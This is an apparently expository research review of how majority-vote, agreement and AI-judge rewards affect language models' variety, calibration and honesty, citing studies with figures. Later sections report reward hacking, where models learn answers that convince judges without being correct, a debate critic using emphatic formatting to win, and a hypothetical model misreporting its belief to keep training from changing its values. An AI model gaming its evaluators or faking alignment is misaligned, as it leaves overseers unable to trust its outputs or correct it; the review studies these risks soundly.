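Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. For 100 of these requests, they sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings of every pair. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

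As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues also compared responses to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary, whoever wrote them. They used a stricter baseline of paired responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how they sorted responses into ideas.

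The effect is smaller against this baseline, but it remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The comparison is rough because the chart behind the 61 percent figure seems to count requests by average similarity rather than individual pairs.

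The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the metaphor about time, where responses appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of the original responses by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent, and the rest used many other comparisons. The responses were therefore heavily concentrated on one metaphor rather than two. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious, describing the two groups as regions of a chart and the unrelated pairs as only a reference for scale.

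Neither study can show whether models are less varied than people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues started to collect human responses online, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The coordination tests by Aharon and colleagues did include people, and the models agreed much more than people did when both were merely picking an option. But those tests used short lists of options, which is very different from asking for a metaphor.

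A simple prompt can bring back some of the missing variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the responses they could classify. But more responses became hard to classify, and the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

### A preference for familiar text

Part of the similarity may come from the people who rate responses. In ordinary preference training, people rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to score well with the reward model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward for a response $y$ as

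$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the model gave it before preference training, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias.

To estimate $\alpha$, they compared 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had scored as equally correct. On average, the more predictable response received a higher helpfulness score, and $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model they used to measure predictability. Because the pairs were matched only on correctness, some of this preference may have been for clearer writing, which is also easier to predict.

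The effect on training follows from the same calculation as the best response to a single vote. If a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the policy near the original model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good responses, the last factor is the same, so training raises each original probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Suppose a model tells one joke 60 percent of the time and an equally good one 40 percent of the time. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the power is 6, so the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^6\approx11.4$, and the model now tells the first joke 92 percent of the time. The change stops there because the penalty is always measured against the original model. Majority-vote training has little or no such penalty, so it can keep shifting probability toward one answer until no others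 are left.

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt could recover much of the lost variety. When they asked a model for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, its creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Other parts of training besides preference ratings also affect how varied a model's output is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows Olmo 3, a family of open models, through several stages of training and finds that the same method removes more or less variety depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate examples can make its output more varied than the examples.

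All of this evidence concerns ordinary training on text, examples and human preferences, and none of it tests a reward for agreement. It would bear on agreement rewards if AI judges shared the raters' taste for familiar responses, because a panel of such judges would then agree on the familiar response. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) looked for this taste in two families of small models. Training made the models' own short stories 7 to 9 percent more predictable to an outside model in one family and 24 to 25 percent more predictable in the other. But when judging which story was better, the trained models hardly favored predictable stories more than the untrained ones did. With only ten writing prompts, the study could have missed a shift of up to about 3 percentage points on a typical pair.

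Jiang and colleagues found that judges' scores matched human ratings less well on responses that people disagreed about. So where tastes differ, several judges can agree on a score that few readers would give.

### What majority voting does to variety

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of an agreement reward directly. They trained some models on majority votes and others with EVOL-RL, their own method, which also rewards novelty. For both, they compared pass@1, the accuracy of single answers, with pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct. Each table cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base.

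| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Majority vote | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |
| MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |

The third row shows the most extreme result. After majority-vote training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, pass@1 and pass@16 were equal, which can happen only if the model's samples on each problem were all right or all wrong. It solved five problems every time and never solved the other 25. Before training, the model would have solved nearly ten when given 16 attempts at each. Its responses also became shorter, and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell early in training and stayed low.

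The loss did not occur in every test. When Zhou and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on a bigger set of mathematics problems, majority voting raised pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30.8 to 35.9 percent. Pass@16 on the science questions of GPQA fell from 88.0 to 77.1 percent, but this drop is hard to interpret because each question has four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right one 99 percent of the time, so a model can lose points by guessing less.

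EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote but changes the reward for each rollout. Rollouts that match the majority receive between 0.5 and 1, and valid rollouts that don't receive between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, rollouts receive more if their reasoning is unlike the others'. EVOL-RL measures this by a rollout's average similarity to others on its side of the vote and its similarity to the closest match in the whole group. In the Australian example, the most original argument for "Canberra" still receives at least one point less than the most repetitive argument for "Sydney". The method also adds an entropy bonus and loosens the limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a rare but highly rewarded response.

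All three additions contributed. For the model trained on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0 percent. For the model trained on AIME 2024, the entropy bonus mattered more, and without it the model performed about as well as it had before training.

Hwang and Hwang found that a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but lost most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. EVOL-RL avoided this trade-off, possibly because it rewards different reasoning without rewarding a different final answer. The two studies used different problems and settings, though, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

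Gold labels can also reduce variety, because correct answers receive the same reward whether a model uses one method or five. When Zhou and colleagues added the same three components to training with gold labels, pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025, compared with gold labels alone. Some of the loss of variety under majority voting is therefore a general effect of reinforcement learning, although training with gold labels narrows a model toward correct answers.

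### When agreement becomes weaker evidence

As a model's rollouts become more alike, their agreement may become a less reliable sign that they are right. Suppose the majority answer is right on half of all questions. Before training, at least nine in ten rollouts agree on 80 percent of the questions where the majority is right and on 20 percent of those where it is wrong, so an answer with that much agreement is correct 80 percent of the time. If training raises those figures to 99 and 90 percent, such an answer is correct only about 52 percent of the time, even though the majority is right as often as before.

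This would undermine any method that relies more on strong majorities than on weak ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a vote can go wrong either because the model's most common answer is wrong or because a small sample misses the most common answer. Uniform rollouts nearly eliminate the second problem, which makes votes very repeatable, but they do nothing about the first. Wang and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of training, and the part of it due to systematically wrong labels need not shrink as the training data grows.

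Training on votes could create a feedback loop in which more uniform answers make wrong votes harder to detect or overturn, and training on those votes makes answers more uniform still. Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop, but there is evidence for parts of it. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024, the winning answer's share of the vote rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with gold labels, without a matching gain in accuracy.

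Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring the next step. For questions where the majority was wrong, they counted how often at least one rollout was right. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1 to 38.3 percent with majority voting and rose from 45.3 to 55.5 percent with EVOL-RL. But the set of questions changed during training, because a question drops out once the majority gets it right, and the remaining ones are probably harder. Following a fixed set of questions would avoid this problem.

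To measure the loop, researchers would also have to record at each stage of training how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct. They could then restore variety in one copy of the model partway through and see whether its later votes were more accurate.

A similar loop could connect different developers' models if they learned from one another's outputs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the similar responses they found, and warn that combining models may add less variety than it seems to. But models can write similarly without making the same errors, as Tieman and Markou's comparison of models showed.

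### False beliefs and false reports

Suppose majority-vote training leaves a model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The model may have something like a false belief if it treats Sydney as the capital in general, so that it also places Parliament there and sends a traveler there to visit an embassy. Or it may still work out that the capital is Canberra but write "Sydney" at the end, which is a false report because it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true.

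When majority voting rewards a wrong answer, it also reinforces the reasoning that preceded it, because an update makes everything in a rewarded rollout more likely. For example, most rollouts might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. If their reasoning is that the largest city must be the capital, the model learns that reasoning along with the answer. If their reasoning leads to "Canberra" but they then answer "Sydney", the model learns to disregard its own conclusion.

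The first way to check whether a false answer reflects a false belief is to read the model's reasoning. The model that correctly calculated how much sugar to dissolve and then answered 0 was clearly not reporting its own result. Reasoning that supports a false answer is less clear evidence, since a model can argue for an answer that it would reject in another setting. Researchers could therefore test the same fact in tasks that training never rewarded, such as saying where Australia's Parliament meets or correcting an essay that calls Sydney the capital. The error should also appear in these tasks if it reflects a false belief, but should mostly be limited to the rewarded format if it is only a false report.

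Researchers could also retrain the model briefly with gold labels on some of the questions. If its answers to the remaining questions recovered immediately, it had probably kept the knowledge. Both tests need results from before the majority-vote training to show whether the model knew the answers then. Probes of the model's activations could also help, though they may detect a salient feature instead of the truth.

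A false report is not necessarily a deliberate lie. A model that answers 0 to every question may only have learned a habit. To show that it answered strategically, researchers would need evidence that it had considered how its answer would affect its reward or training.

Suppose a model believes one answer is right, but reasons that giving the expected answer instead will keep training from changing its values, and then gives the expected answer. That reasoning would be evidence that the model deliberately misreported its belief. This could happen under any reward, including a reward for agreement, if the model expects a particular answer to earn it.

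### Overconfidence

A model can also mislead people by being too sure of its answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. A natural measure of its confidence is the share of rollouts that give the same answer to a question. Majority-vote training pushes this share toward 100 percent on every question, so the model stays calibrated only if nearly all its answers are right. The small model that Wang and colleagues trained on AIME 2025 ended with almost complete agreement and no correct answers, which is close to the worst possible calibration.

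Other kinds of training also make models overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that training models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. It adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. Training on problems with known answers can also increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on such problems in mathematics raised its average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

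There is still reason to expect agreement rewards to cause more overconfidence. When the model never answers a question correctly, gold labels produce no update, but a majority vote still selects a wrong answer and makes the model more certain of it. Gold labels can cause overconfidence on such questions only through training on other questions.

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, RLCR, which adds a Brier score for the stated confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. Both parts of the reward need gold labels. If a developer used the majority answer instead, the model would learn to state its chance of matching the majority. In the Australian example, it would earn the most reward by stating 70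 percent confidence in "Sydney", and later 98 percent, even though that answer is wrong.

### Training toward a debate's consensus

Samanta and colleagues had three copies of a model debate, then trained the model to prefer responses that matched the final majority answer over those that did not. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy without debate rose from 22.9 to 46.0 percent on MATH problems and from 57.9 to 77.4 percent on grade-school problems.

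The agents also agreed more after training. For the smallest model, on grade-school problems, all three gave the same final answer 43.4 percent of the time, up from 13.4 percent. Some of this increase came from more responses reaching a readable answer within the 256-token limit. The share without one fell from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted when they removed the limit during testing.

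This training also raised the chance that at least one of many samples was correct, unlike most of the majority-vote runs by Zhou and colleagues. The debates took place before each round of training, so the labels stayed fixed while the model changed, which removes some of the feedback that narrows a policy. The starting models were also weak enough to improve a lot just by completing more solutions.

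Labels from the debates worked about as well as gold labels. In one comparison using GRPO, the agents' vote after a debate was right on 44.8 percent of MATH problems when they were trained on debate labels and 48.6 percent when they were trained on gold labels. On grade-school problems, the figures were 84.2 and 83.2 percent.

Debate accounts for only part of the larger gains. On grade-school problems, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama on simple majority votes with GRPO lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points, while training it on debates with a preference method raised it by 18.2. But the same kind of preference method raised accuracy by 12.9 points when used with simple majority votes. Most of the difference therefore came from the training method, and about 5 points came from the debate.

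For honesty, it matters why agents change their answers. An agent earns the same reward whether it finds a mistake in its own work or gives way because the other two agree, so the training could teach a model to defer to its peers. Trained models are also more accurate when working alone, so they learned more than deference. Counting how often an agent abandons a correct initial answer, before and after training, would show whether they also learned to defer. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify a model's existing biases and does not check the steps of its reasoning.

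### Answers that convince the judge

When AI judges decide the reward, a model can increase its reward by becoming more convincing instead of more correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. The share of answers accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share correct stayed at about 20 percent.

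The wrong answers also convinced judges that were not used in the training. The table shows how often each judge accepted a wrong answer.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

When three judges from different developers had to agree, they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, compared with about 47 percent expected if their mistakes had been independent. When unanimous approval was the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 percent. Using gold labels as the reward instead did not inflate the judge's acceptance rate.

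These results come from a setting unusually favorable to persuasion. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning step by step, which is why it got only a fifth of the problems right. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason normally, the gap was about 9 to 13 points. In a repeat with Gemma as the model, training inflated the judge's approval in three of five runs.

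The results do not show that the model knew its answers were wrong. Training may have selected the kinds of mistakes that judges miss. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before and neatly presented, but their arithmetic was faulty.

When the judge was told to recalculate the answer, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing reduced that to 1.2 percent, even though it could see the model's answer all along. This rule works because the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems itself. In effect, it rewards agreement with a much more accurate solver, so an error that the judge shares would still pass. In a programming test, the same rule helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made a weaker one easier to fool.

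### Paying a critic to disagree

Developers will often need a judge to evaluate work it could not have done itself. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a debate for this purpose in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with one side rewarded for preventing agreement. One model plays both "Alice", who solves a competition mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticizes her solution. A weaker model reads the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes favor Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Samanta and colleagues, by contrast, reward agents for ending on the same side.

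Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with gold labels reached 77.3 percent, so adding Bob closed about 45 percent of the gap to that figure. The gain at the peak is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob offset this.

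The critic can also fool the judge. In early experiments with no length limit, Bob's criticism grew longer and longer, he won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited him to at most 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's own summary, that even with this limit Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A short limit may also keep him from explaining a real flaw.

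Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers would use only Alice's first solution from the debate. They compare him to a defense lawyer who has to argue the case whether or not the client is guilty. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so rewarding Bob for misleading the judge could make Alice less honest as well. Any such dishonesty would show up in her accuracy on mathematics problems only if it led her to give wrong answers.
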